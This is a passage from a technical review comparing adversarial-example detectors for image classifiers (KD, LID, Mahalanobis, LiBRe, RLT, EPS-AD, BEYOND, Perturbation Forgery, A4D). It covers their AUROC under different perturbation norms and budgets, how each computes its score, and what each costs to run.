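| Detector | FGSM | FGSM (l2) | BIM | BIM (l2) | PGD | PGD (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
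| LID | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.983 |
| MD | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| LiBRe | 0.989 | 0.871 | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| S-N | 0.983 | 0.883 | 0.721 | 0.676 | 0.897 | 0.951 |
| EPS-N | 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.922 | 0.717 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| EPS-AD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For KD, LID and MD, the norm makes almost no difference. Each l2 result is within 0.01 of its l-infinity counterpart.

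The norm matters much more for S-N and for EPS-N, which averages the diffusion model's corrections over several noise levels and takes the length of the average. EPS-N drops by 0.18 for FGSM and by 0.20 for BIM. EPS-AD, which also uses the average's direction, has no such drop. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the length alone discards too much information. Diffusion models also learn from evenly spread noise, and signed noise is more like that than l2 noise is.

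PGD doesn't fit the pattern, because S-N and EPS-N detect its l2 version at least as well as the ordinary one. The noise from PGD's random start may again be the reason.

LiBRe loses 0.12 on FGSM but almost nothing on BIM or PGD. Deng and colleagues train it to be uncertain about images with uniform random noise, so it may have learned to recognise noise like that left by FGSM. On CIFAR-10, where S-N is already close to 1, its drops are smaller, at 0.01 for FGSM and 0.03 for BIM.

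### How AUROC changes with the budget

Zhang and colleagues tested every budget from 1/255 to 8/255 on both datasets. Most detectors did badly at 1/255 and improved from there, while EPS-AD was nearly flat above 2/255. Deng and colleagues had tested some of the same detectors at 16/255, also on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which extends the range:

| Detector and attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
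| KD, BIM | 0.831 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| LID, BIM | 0.771 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| LiBRe, BIM | 0.715 | 0.927 | 0.984 |
| KD, FGSM | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.639 |
| LID, FGSM | 0.777 | 0.891 | 0.846 |
| LiBRe, FGSM | 0.565 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

The scores in the BIM rows all rise as the budget grows, although part of the last increase may come from Deng and colleagues' longer attack (20 steps instead of 5). FGSM takes one step in both papers, so its rows are easier to compare. KD's score on FGSM falls as the budget grows. The first drop is within the sampling error. The second is larger than that, but it could come from differences between the two papers' versions of KD.

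Perturbation size also affects which detector scores higher. Against FGSM, KD's AUROC is 0.17 higher than LiBRe's at 1/255 but 0.28 lower at 4/255. Deng and colleagues trained LiBRe with random noise between 8/255 and 32/255, which may explain why it misses the smallest perturbations.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, doubling the maximum perturbation size from 2/255 to 4/255 raised MD's AUROC on PGD from 0.882 to 0.986, but KD's only from 0.887 to 0.901. On CW, KD's AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.834.

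Yun and colleagues combine recovery testing (RT) with logit-layer testing (LT) in a score called RLT. LT alters the image slightly and compares the change in the classifier's output with the change in its internal layers. They tested FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.10, using detectors with shortened training. As the budget grew, RT and RLT generally improved, while LT often got worse.

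They don't explain why LT declines. The reason may be that LT gives more weight to images on which the classifier is unsure, and a larger budget lets an attack push an image well past the decision boundary, where the classifier is confident again.

### Why larger changes are usually easier to detect

Scores vary even among clean images, and a detector has to distinguish the effect of an attack from that variation. Suppose the clean scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an attack raises every score by g. The AUROC is then Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0.76 for g = 1, 0.92 for g = 2 and 0.998 for g = 4. Because the AUROC flattens as it approaches 1, a table in which every detector has an AUROC above 0.99 gives little information about which is best.

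Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for their method, under the simplifying assumption that images follow a Gaussian distribution. In that case, the attack shifts the average correction in proportion to the perturbation but doesn't change the spread of the corrections.

If a score is based on the length of the correction, quadrupling the perturbation should raise g about sixteenfold, not just fourfold. This is because two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. S-N had an AUROC of 0.535 on PGD at 1/255, which corresponds to g = 0.12. Raising g sixteenfold gives an AUROC of 0.92 at 4/255, and Zhang and colleagues measured 0.897. Raising it fourfold would have given only 0.64.

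None of this helps a detector whose score doesn't track the distance from the original image. For KD, an attack with a larger budget can move an image further into the region of the wrong class, where known images are denser. This could explain the fall on CW. It is a weaker explanation for FGSM, which takes only one step and does not aim at a particular class.

A detector may also respond to noise in general. Yun and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to clean images and keeping those whose predicted class stayed the same. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images, RLT flagged 4.8% of these noisy images at a noise level of 4/255, 4.5% at 8/255 and 17.5% at 32/255. So at the perturbation budgets in most tables, RLT responds to something more specific than the size of the perturbation. S-N would probably do worse on this test.

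### Unequal budgets in one row

For their main tables, Yun and colleagues ran FGSM with a budget of 0.05 (12.8 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale) and PGD with 0.02 (5.1 levels), following earlier papers so that the detectors would be comparable. Their summary of attack settings gives 8/255, or about 0.031 (8 levels), for the other attacks.

Detectors can still be compared fairly within a column, but attacks can't be compared fairly along a row because their budgets differ. On CIFAR-10, the detector by Hu and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.845 for FGSM and 0.586 for PGD. The FGSM images had two and a half times the budget, so this gap doesn't show that the detector is better against one-step attacks. LT has a slightly lower AUROC for FGSM (0.975) than for PGD (0.986), as one would expect from a score that often declines as the budget grows.

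Yun and colleagues' other results show how much this matters for RLT. Its AUROC on FGSM at 0.05 was 0.9985. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, at least 5% of the clean images score higher than any adversarial image the detector misses. Missing a fraction m of the adversarial images therefore lowers the AUROC by at least 0.05m, so RLT missed at most 0.0015/0.05, or 3%, of the FGSM images. When Yun and colleagues ran all the attacks at 8/255, it missed 15% of the FGSM images at that false-positive rate and under 1% of the PGD images. FGSM was the hardest of the four attacks to detect at equal budgets, although it looks almost perfectly detectable in the main table.

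### What a fair comparison across norms has to state

A table that mixes norms needs more than a value of ε. To make its columns comparable, it has to give:

- the norm, the range of the pixel values and the image size;
- for l2 attacks, whether ε is the total length or the root-mean-square change;
- the typical size that the changes actually reached, in both norms;
- the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images;
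- the AUROC at several budgets, including zero.

An attack may not use its whole budget, so the size of the perturbation it produces matters. Shirian and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the length of each successful limited perturbation, then rerunning the unlimited attack on the same image with that length as its budget.

At a budget of zero, the AUROC should be about 0.5, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests this is worth checking. They removed the diffusion model from EPS-AD and compared the raw images instead. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.72 for all twelve attacks, and doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 raised it by less than 0.005. If it stays near 0.70 down to a budget of zero, the detector is separating the two sets of images by something other than the attack. This is possible because Zhang and colleagues drew the clean and adversarial images from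 different photographs.

Researchers can match budgets by l2 length or by the damage to the classifier. To match by damage, they need the classifier's accuracy at each budget, which Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, obtained by searching for the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. Yun and colleagues similarly set their l2 budget for PGD to 0.6, the first value they tried that reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. RLT's AUROC was 0.981 at that budget and 0.995 for l-infinity PGD, which also reduced accuracy to zero. But many budgets do this, and even an l-infinity budget of 0.02 allows an l2 length of up to 1.11, almost twice that of the l2 attack. The l2 images may have been harder to detect because of their norm or because the changes were smaller.

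## How do the main detectors compute their scores?

A detector's score depends on what it compares the image with. KD, LID, MD, feature squeezing, LiBRe and RLT use the classifier they protect, and most of them use its internal layers, so users have to refit them when the classifier changes. EPS-AD, BEYOND, Perturbation Forgery and A4D rely mainly on a second network. Depending on its design, a detector may need examples of attacks, access to the classifier, an outside model or a lot of computing time.

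In the formulas below, z(x) stands for the features of an image x, the numbers that one layer of the classifier outputs for it.

### Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance

Feinman and colleagues proposed kernel density (KD) in 2017. It measures how closely known images of the predicted class surround the input in the classifier's last hidden layer:

KD(x) = average of exp( −‖z(x) − z(x_i)‖² / 2h² ), over training images x_i of the predicted class

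The bandwidth h sets how close a known image must be to contribute much to the density. Zhang and colleagues set it to 10 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. With h = 10, three known images at distances 5, 10 and 15 contribute 0.88, 0.61 and 0.32, which average to a density of 0.60. At distances 20, 25 and 30, the density is only 0.06. A low density is suspicious because it suggests that the predicted class has changed but the image does not lie where pictures of that class usually do.

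Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2018, ignores how far away the known images are and looks at how their distances are spread. The detector takes a batch of known images and finds the k nearest to the input, at distances r_1 to r_k in increasing order:

LID(x) = −1 / ( average of ln(r_i / r_k) )

Here is the calculation for two images with four neighbours each:

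| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 3.5, 3.8, 4 |
| Divided by the largest | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1 | 0.75, 0.875, 0.95, 1 |
| Logarithms | −1.39, −0.69, −0.29, 0 | −0.29, −0.13, −0.05, 0 |
| Average | −0.59 | −0.12 |
| LID | 1.7 | 8.5 |

The result estimates a number of dimensions. If points are spread evenly, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, multiplies it by four on a plane, and multiplies it by 2 to the power m in m dimensions. In many dimensions, most neighbours therefore lie near the outer edge of the search, as they do for image B. LID is based on the idea that clean images lie close to a surface with few dimensions and that an attack pushes an image off it, which raises the estimate. Multiplying all the distances by ten would leave LID unchanged but would reduce KD almost to zero.

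Mahalanobis distance (MD), from a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues, replaces the individual known images with a summary of each class. It uses the average features μ_c of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes:

MD(x) = smallest value over c of (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ scales each difference relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the class average by 2 in the first feature alone is one standard deviation away, so its MD is 1. The same difference in the second feature alone is four standard deviations, so the MD is 16.

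None of these formulas uses adversarial images, but the versions in the main tables need them for training. LID and MD produce a value for each of several layers, and these values must be combined into one score. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression for all three detectors, learning a weight for each value from clean, noisy and adversarial examples. The fitted weights also determine whether a high or a low value counts as suspicious. Deng and colleagues trained separate KD and LID detectors for each attack.

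### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing in 2017. It simplifies the image, for example by rounding its pixel values or smoothing them, and checks how much the classifier's output changes. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities and s is one such simplification, called a squeezer, the score is

FS(x) = largest value over s of ‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

If a classifier gives an adversarial image probabilities of (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) and the squeezed version (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the score is 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.05 = 1.30, out of a maximum of 2. A clean image that goes from (0.92, 0.05, 0.03) to (0.88, 0.08, 0.04) scores 0.08.

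Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values, spaced 17 levels apart on the 0–255 scale. If an attack changes a value by 4 levels, the rounded value stays the same about three times out of four. The other values change by 17 levels, so rounding breaks up the attack's pattern but doesn't remove it.

Feature squeezing needs one extra pass through the classifier for each squeezer and some clean images to set the threshold, but no training or adversarial images. Yun and colleagues point out that the method assumes the perturbation is too fragile to survive squeezing, and that coarse squeezing can cause false alarms on clean images. They leave feature squeezing out of their main tables, as do Deng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, so readers cannot directly compare its AUROC with that of the other detectors.

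### LiBRe: disagreement among copies

LiBRe, short for lightweight Bayesian refinement, measures how much several versions of the classifier disagree. A Bayesian network treats its weights as uncertain and averages over many plausible values, which is expensive for a large network. Deng and colleagues reduce the cost by making 20 copies of only the last block of layers, while all the earlier layers stay shared. The score is the variance of the features that the T = 20 copies produce:

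U(x) = 1/(T − 1) · sum of ‖z_t(x) − z̄(x)‖²

where z_t(x) comes from copy t and z̄(x) is the average over all copies. If there were just two copies, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), U would be 1. With (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) it would be 0.01.

The copies start out identical and must be trained to differ. For each training image, the procedure picks one copy at random and updates that copy and the shared layers. It also adds uniform random noise to training images and rewards pairs of copies for producing different features on the noisy versions. The reward stops growing once the squared distance between the features reaches 0.5 on ImageNet, because clean images usually have a variance below that.

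Ablation tests, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a method, show that these choices matter. For a simpler Bayesian detector on ImageNet, adding the noise training raised the AUROC on FGSM from 0.029 to 0.990. Without it, the detector almost always gave clean images higher uncertainty scores than FGSM images. When Deng and colleagues picked one copy for a whole batch instead of one for each image, LiBRe's AUROC on FGSM fell from 1.000 to 0.433. Replacing the variance of the features with the variance of the output probabilities lowered its AUROC on PGD from 0.994 to 0.361. They attribute this second drop to the last step of the network, which discards information that doesn't help to choose a class.

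LiBRe needs no adversarial images, but its users must be able to fine-tune the classifier. On ImageNet, this took six passes through the training data. The fine-tuned classifier replaces the original and averages predictions over the 20 copies. Its accuracy was almost the same as the original's (76.19% against 76.13%).

### RLT: reconstruction errors and unstable outputs

Yun and colleagues base RLT on the assumption that an attack's effect on the features grows sharply at only a few layers. They tested this by comparing clean images with altered versions of them. At each layer, they measured the average squared change per feature and divided it by the previous layer's value to get the growth.

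The test covered 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. On average, growth in at least one layer exceeded the normal range for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of images with harmless changes such as crops, flips and random noise. For attacked images, the layer with the most growth accounted for 70% of the total growth.

A detector in use has no clean version of the image to compare with, so recovery testing (RT) looks for the same effect indirectly. Yun and colleagues train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last one. If an attack has changed an earlier layer in a way that the last layer doesn't reflect, the reconstruction should be poor. With n reconstructed layers and squared errors e_1 to e_n, the score is

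RT(x) = ( ln n − H ) · ln( average error )

H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax has turned them into shares that add up to 1. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all the errors are equal. Two images with the same average error can therefore have different scores:

| Errors at four layers | Average error | ln n − H | RT |
|---|---|---|---|
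| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 1.12 | 0.78 |

If the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and uneven errors lower the score instead of raising it.

The concentration of errors in a few layers contributes little to RT's performance. RT's average AUROC over five attacks on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.0 percentage points when Yun and colleagues removed that factor and kept only the size of the errors, and by 10.0 points when they kept only the concentration. RT mostly relies on large errors wherever they occur, although the assumption about a few large shifts may well be true.

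RT cannot check the classifier's final output, because there is no later layer from which to reconstruct it. Logit-layer testing (LT) covers this gap by comparing the changes that a few learned transformations W of the image cause in the output and in the features:

LT(x) = average over W of [ ln( H(p(x)) · D_out ) − ln( D_feat ) ]

Here H(p(x)) is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. D_feat is the average squared change in the features. D_out is the squared distance between the new probabilities and a list that gives the originally predicted class a probability of 1. The transformations initially leave the image unchanged, and training on clean images then adjusts them to minimize LT. The trained transformations disturb the features of a clean image but barely affect the classifier's output.

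If the transformation changes the predicted class, D_out is at least 0.5. Let q be the new probability of the original class. The new top class must have a probability of at least q, so D_out is at least (1 − q)² + q², which is at least 0.5. If the original class keeps a probability of 0.95, D_out is at most 0.005. With everything else equal, this hundredfold difference adds at least ln 100, or 4.6, to LT.

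All three parts of LT matter, though not for every attack. Removing the entropy term lowered its AUROC on PGD from 0.986 to 0.594. Removing the feature term lowered AUROC to 0.500 on AutoAttack but raised it from 0.971 to 0.993 on CW.

RT and LT have different scales, so RLT converts each into a percentile among clean images and then into the matching value of a standard normal distribution. It squares the two values and adds them. For example, if an image's RT is at the 97.5th percentile and its LT is at the median, the two values are 1.96 and 0, so its RLT is 3.84.

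Because of the squaring, an image with its RT at the 2.5th percentile gets the same score as one at the 97.5th, so RLT flags unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. The percentiles are also capped, so all images with a more extreme RT than every clean reference image get the same percentile-based value for RT, however extreme they are.

Fitting RLT requires clean images and access to the classifier's layers. The classifier itself stays unchanged.

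### EPS-AD: a diffusion model and a set of clean images

EPS-AD uses a diffusion model and doesn't use the classifier. For any noisy image, the diffusion model can estimate the direction in which the image would become more probable, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the pixels. This gradient is also called a score, but we call it a "correction" to avoid confusion with the detector's own score.

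The method first adds noise to the image at many levels, then averages the model's corrections:

S(x) = average over t from 1 to T of correction(x_t, t)

where x_t is the image with noise of level t. The diffusion model has 1,000 levels, of which Zhang and colleagues use the first 20 on CIFAR-10 and the first 50 on ImageNet. They then compare S(x) with the corrections for n clean images by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two sets of samples. Here one of the sets contains only the image being tested:

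MMD² = average of k(S(x_i), S(x_j)) − 2 · average of k(S(x_i), S(x)) + k(S(x), S(x))

The kernel k measures how similar two corrections are, from 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the corrections of the clean images have an average similarity of 0.85 to one another. A new clean image whose correction has an average similarity of 0.80 to them has an MMD² of 0.85 − 2 × 0.80 + 1 = 0.25. An adversarial image whose correction has an average similarity of 0.20 to them has an MMD² of 0.85 − 2 × 0.20 + 1 = 1.45.

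Only the middle term differs between test images, since the first doesn't involve the test image and the last is always 1. EPS-AD therefore ranks images by their average similarity to clean ones, as KD does. Unlike KD, it learns its kernel and compares diffusion corrections instead of the classifier's features.

Unlike a detector trained only on clean images, EPS-AD needs adversarial images to learn its kernel. Zhang and colleagues trained the kernel on 10,000 clean images, 10,000 FGSM images and 10,000 images from the l2 version of FGSM, with an attack budget of 1/255. They used the same trained kernel for all other attacks and budgets, so EPS-AD needs far less knowledge of the attack than their versions of KD, LID and MD.

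EPS-AD needs the corrections. In the raw-pixel test described earlier, its AUROC on ImageNet fell from about 1.0 to about 0.71. Adding noise to the image before computing the corrections matters less. Without that step, the AUROC at 1/255 fell from 0.964 to 0.927 on PGD, and by about 0.02 on average over the twelve attacks.

The number of noise levels has a large effect on AUROC. Against l2 FGSM on ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.691 with 10 levels, 0.992 with 20, 1.000 with 50 and 0.993 with 100. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings that worked best in this test and in a similar one on CIFAR-10, so they used an attack to tune the detector as well as to train its kernel.

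The diffusion model doesn't have to be trained on the same dataset as the images being tested. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a model trained on ImageNet gave an AUROC of 0.999 on PGD, compared with 0.997 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

A detector that relies on a diffusion model may also miss attacks that use one. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested EPS-AD on Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model to make its images look natural. The AUROC was 0.151, so EPS-AD usually rated the clean photographs as more suspicious than the attacked ones. A likely reason is that the attack's diffusion model had already made the images more probable under EPS-AD's diffusion model.

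### BEYOND: agreement among augmented copies

BEYOND, which He and colleagues published in 2024, uses a self-supervised encoder. This is a network that learns without labels to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture. The detector makes many augmented copies of the input, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and runs two checks on each copy:

- whether a classification layer on top of the encoder gives the copy the label that the protected classifier gave the original;
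- whether the encoder's features for the copy are similar enough to those for the original.

It then counts how many copies pass each check and flags the image if either count is too low. For a clean picture of a ship, the encoder should still identify most copies as a ship. If an attack has made the classifier label the ship a frog, the encoder may still identify most copies as a ship, because the attacker designed the perturbation for a different network.

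BEYOND needs no adversarial images, and it needs only the predicted label from the classifier. It also needs an encoder that suits the images, and Yun and colleagues note that one may not be available for a specialised field.

### Perturbation Forgery: training on synthetic attacks

Perturbation Forgery, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains an ordinary image classifier to answer "clean" or "adversarial". The score is the network's output. What is unusual is the training data, since the adversarial examples are imitations:

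1. Run FGSM on 1,000 images and subtract the originals, which leaves only the perturbations.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to these perturbations.
3. For each training batch, shift the distribution's mean and covariance by random amounts and draw new noise from it.
4. Keep the noise only along edges in the important parts of each picture, and set it to zero elsewhere.
5. Add the result to half of the images in the batch, and train the network to tell the two halves apart.

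The second step needs too much memory for a full-size image. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so its covariance matrix would have almost 39 billion entries and take up about 155 gigabytes. According to the supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, the method instead generates the noise in patches of 32 by 32 pixels and tiles them to fill the image. The synthetic noise therefore cannot contain patterns that stretch across patches.

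The formula for the third step keeps only noise samples with a low probability, but according to the text, the threshold excludes those samples. Anyone who reimplements this step has to choose which to follow.

The fourth step is meant for attacks that use generative networks, which concentrate their changes on edges and objects. It needs two extra models during training, one that finds the main object in the image and one that shows which areas a classifier relies on. The edge filter mattered much more than either model. Removing the filter lowered the AUROC on Diff-PGD from 0.922 to 0.555, while removing one of the models lowered it by less than 0.02.

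Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the noise distributions of all attacks are close together. The proof uses only the fact that every attack stays within its budget. Each distribution is within ε of no change, so any two are within 2ε of each other. The same holds for harmless random noise of that size, so the theorem does not explain why a detector trained on attack noise should recognise attacks in particular. The evidence for the method is therefore its test results.

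According to the supplement, the size of the random shifts in the third step has to be found by trial and error. The network also has to be trained on images of the same resolution as those it will be used on.

### A4D: similarity to captions

A4D is the newest of these detectors and needs the least fitting. Krakover, Levi and colleagues built it on CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions (*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, 2026). CLIP turns each image and each caption into a vector, and the vectors of a matching image and caption point in nearly the same direction. A4D measures the similarity between the input image and ten fixed captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with unnatural texture".

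To turn ten similarities into one score, it uses 200 clean images. It first rescales each caption's similarities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over these images. It then finds the first principal component v, the combination of captions along which the clean images vary most. The score of a new image with rescaled similarities u_1 to u_10 is

A4D(x) = u_1·v_1 + u_2·v_2 + … + u_10·v_10

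With only two captions and equal weights of 0.71, an image with rescaled similarities of 2 and 1.5 would score 2.5.

The component describes only how clean images differ from one another, so it detects attacks only if they happen to push images in the same direction. Its sign is arbitrary, because v and −v describe the same component, but the wrong sign would turn an AUROC of 0.98 into 0.02. A user therefore needs a rule for choosing it, such as making most of the weights positive so that similarity to the captions counts as suspicious.

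Krakover and colleagues call the method zero-shot, meaning it needs no examples of attacks, but attacks did influence its design. They picked the captions by hand, based on how well each one worked on validation images. Small differences in wording matter. "An image with noise" is one of the ten captions, but "A noisy image" failed to separate clean from attacked images.

They also tested the principal component against simpler ways of combining the similarities on attacked images, and chose the principal component, which had an average AUROC of 0.925, against 0.915 for the best alternative. The validation results for this choice match the main results for the same classifier to the last digit on all seven attacks, which suggests that both tables use the same images.

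A4D appears to respond mainly to noise. Its AUROC on images made with a DeiT-Small classifier was at least 0.976 for FGSM, PGD, BIM, AutoAttack and Square, but only 0.773 for CW and 0.786 for DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from CW and DeepFool follow the edges in the image and look less like random noise. Smaller perturbations may also be part of the reason, since these two attacks look for small changes and did not use the fixed budget of 8/255 that the other five did.

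Krakover and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, a standard formula that estimates the amount of noise in an image from its wavelet transform, which separates fine detail from coarse structure. On images from FGSM, a noisy attack, it matched A4D's AUROC of 0.996 when the images were made with a WideResNet, and scored 0.996 against A4D's 0.947 when they were made with a ResNet-34. It was far worse on Square and close to chance on CW and DeepFool.

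Krakover and colleagues believe they were the first to use CLIP to detect attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite related work from about the same time, including a 2025 detector for attacks on models like CLIP and a 2026 detector guided by CLIP.

### What the detectors cost to run

Yun and colleagues compared the computing resources that four detectors need for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The four include the detector by Mao and colleagues, which uses an additional self-supervised model, and LNG (latent neighbourhood graph), which links the input to similar images in a stored reference set.

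| Detector | Operations per image (billions) | Parameters (millions) | Size relative to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 5.25 | 38.12 | 22.02 |
| LNG | 0.286 | 8.33 | 4.81 |
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 | 11.91 |
| RLT | 0.491 | 2.59 | 1.49 |

RLT is the smallest of the four, but LNG needs fewer operations. Yun and colleagues do not state whether the figure for BEYOND covers one pass through its encoder or a pass for every augmented copy, which would multiply the computation.

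The last column also depends heavily on the classifier. A ResNet-110 has only 1.7 million parameters, so almost any outside model is large by comparison. In another comparison by Yun and colleagues, the same self-supervised encoder was 14.8 times as large as the ResNet-110 but only 3.2 times as large as RepVGG, a classifier with 8 million parameters.

RLT can be much smaller than the table suggests. Yun and colleagues varied the size of its reconstruction networks on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For a ResNet-110 classifier, the largest networks had 2.98 times as many parameters as the classifier and reached an AUROC of 0.998 on PGD, while networks with only 0.04 times as many reached 0.996. For the smaller MobileNet classifier, however, shrinking the networks from 1.89 to 0.07 times its size lowered the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.877.

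For ImageNet, the available figures are running times. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both timed LID, LiBRe and EPS-AD:

| Detector | Seconds per image, Zhang and colleagues | Seconds per image, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| KD | 0.029 | – |
| LiBRe | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| MD | 0.069 | – |
| Perturbation Forgery | – | 0.049 |
| EPS-AD | 2.369 | 3.968 |

EPS-AD takes 34 to 118 times as long as the other detectors in Zhang and colleagues' column because it runs a large diffusion model 50 times for every image. On CIFAR-10, with smaller images and 20 noise levels, it took 0.043 seconds, not much more than MD's 0.029. Halving the width and height of the ImageNet images cut EPS-AD's time to 0.780 seconds and lowered its AUROC on l2 FGSM only from 1.000 to 0.999. A4D took 0.009 seconds per image, but Krakover and colleagues processed 64 images at a time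 and excluded loading time.

Heavy computation also leaves gaps in the tables. Krakover and colleagues did not run MD against AutoAttack for two of their four classifiers, and Yun and colleagues did not run any of the older detectors against AutoAttack on ImageNet. As a result, a detector's average may cover fewer attacks than its rivals' averages.

### What each detector requires

Tables of AUROCs usually rank all detectors together, even though some use much more data or computing time than others. In Zhang and colleagues' main tables, KD, LID and MD had examples of the same attack they were tested on. EPS-AD had no such examples for most attacks, but it used a diffusion model trained on a large collection of photographs and took about a hundred times as much computing time as LID on ImageNet. The detector with the highest AUROC may also be unusable in practice. RLT requires access to the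 classifier's internals, and EPS-AD may be too slow to check thousands of images a minute.

The requirements below are those of the versions in the comparisons. All the detectors also need clean images to set a threshold.

| Detector | Adversarial images | Access to the classifier | Outside model | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | Yes, usually from each attack | Last hidden layer | None | Stored features of training images |
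| LID | Yes, usually from each attack | Several layers | None | A batch of known images for comparison |
| MD | Yes, usually from each attack | Several layers | None | Averages and covariance of clean features |
| Feature squeezing | None | Output probabilities | None | One extra pass per squeezer |
| LiBRe | None, but uses random noise | Full, including retraining | None | Six passes through the training data on ImageNet |
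| RLT | None | Many layers and the output | None | Reconstruction networks trained on clean images |
| EPS-AD | 20,000, from FGSM and its l2 version | None | Diffusion model | Over 2 seconds per image on ImageNet |
| BEYOND | None | Predicted label | Self-supervised encoder | Many augmented copies of each image |
| Perturbation Forgery | 1,000, from FGSM | None once trained | Two models, during training only | A new network trained at the right resolution |
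| A4D | None for fitting, some for design choices | None | CLIP | 200 clean images |

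## Which training and test images make a comparison fair?

LID's AUROC against FGSM on CIFAR-10 is 0.92 in the results of Zhang and colleagues and 0.74 in those of Yun and colleagues. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the detector, reports 0.82. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.98 with one classifier and almost 1 with another. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (Long, Lin and Yang, 2024) reports 0.96 and 0.94.

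| Comparison | LID's AUROC on FGSM | Classifier | Largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0.824 | 12-layer convolutional network | Software default |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.982 | DenseNet | 0.21 on average, scale unclear |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.997 | ResNet-34 | 0.25 on average, scale unclear |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.924 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.016 |
| Long and colleagues | 0.961 | VGG-19 | 0.031 |
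| Long and colleagues | 0.940 | ResNet-50 | 0.031 |
| Yun and colleagues | 0.736 | ResNet-110 | 0.05 |

LID's training data included FGSM examples in every row, so an unseen attack cannot explain the low score. Neither can chance, because with Zhang and colleagues' 500 images per side, the margin of error is only about 0.02.

The difference in perturbation budget would predict the opposite of the difference in results. Yun and colleagues list a budget three times as large as Zhang and colleagues', and LID's AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.924 when Zhang and colleagues doubled their budget from 2/255 to 4/255. Lee and colleagues report perturbations that look even larger, but they don't give the scale of the pixel values. If they measured the perturbations after standardising the images, as is common, the size before standardising is about 0.05, the same as in Yun and colleagues' table.

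The difference in classifier could be enough to explain the gap. Switching from VGG-19 to ResNet-50 changed LID's AUROC by only 0.02 in Long and colleagues' test. But when Zhang and colleagues switched to a larger WideResNet trained to resist attacks, LID's AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.763. The ResNet-110 had no such training, so this result shows only that changing the classifier can produce a gap that large.

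Yun and colleagues probably did not measure the 0.74 themselves. The project page for *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, the paper that introduced BEYOND, gives identical LID figures for the same classifier and budgets. If Yun and colleagues took their figures from that work, the explanation lies in how the BEYOND team ran LID.

The remaining possible explanations are the classifier, LID's settings, the treatment of failed attacks and the choice of clean images. Several of these may differ between the two tests, and we can't separate their effects using the published numbers. Running the same LID program on both classifiers, with the same rules for choosing images, would separate them.

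### Seen and unseen attacks

An attack is "seen" if the detector's training data included examples of it. For LID detecting PGD on ImageNet, Yun and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.981 when the attack is seen and 0.526, which is close to guessing, when it is unseen. LNG's AUROC drops from 0.984 to 0.896. BEYOND and RLT use no attack examples, so their scores are the same in the seen and unseen halves of the table.

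Some of LID's drop may be due to the attack that replaced PGD in the training data. The detectors in the unseen half of the table probably trained on CW, since it is the only attack missing there. LID barely detects CW on ImageNet even after training on it, with an AUROC of 0.588, so it may have learned little from the CW images.

Training on FGSM and testing on a stronger attack gives very mixed results:

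| Detector and test attack | Source | Trained on the test attack | Trained on FGSM |
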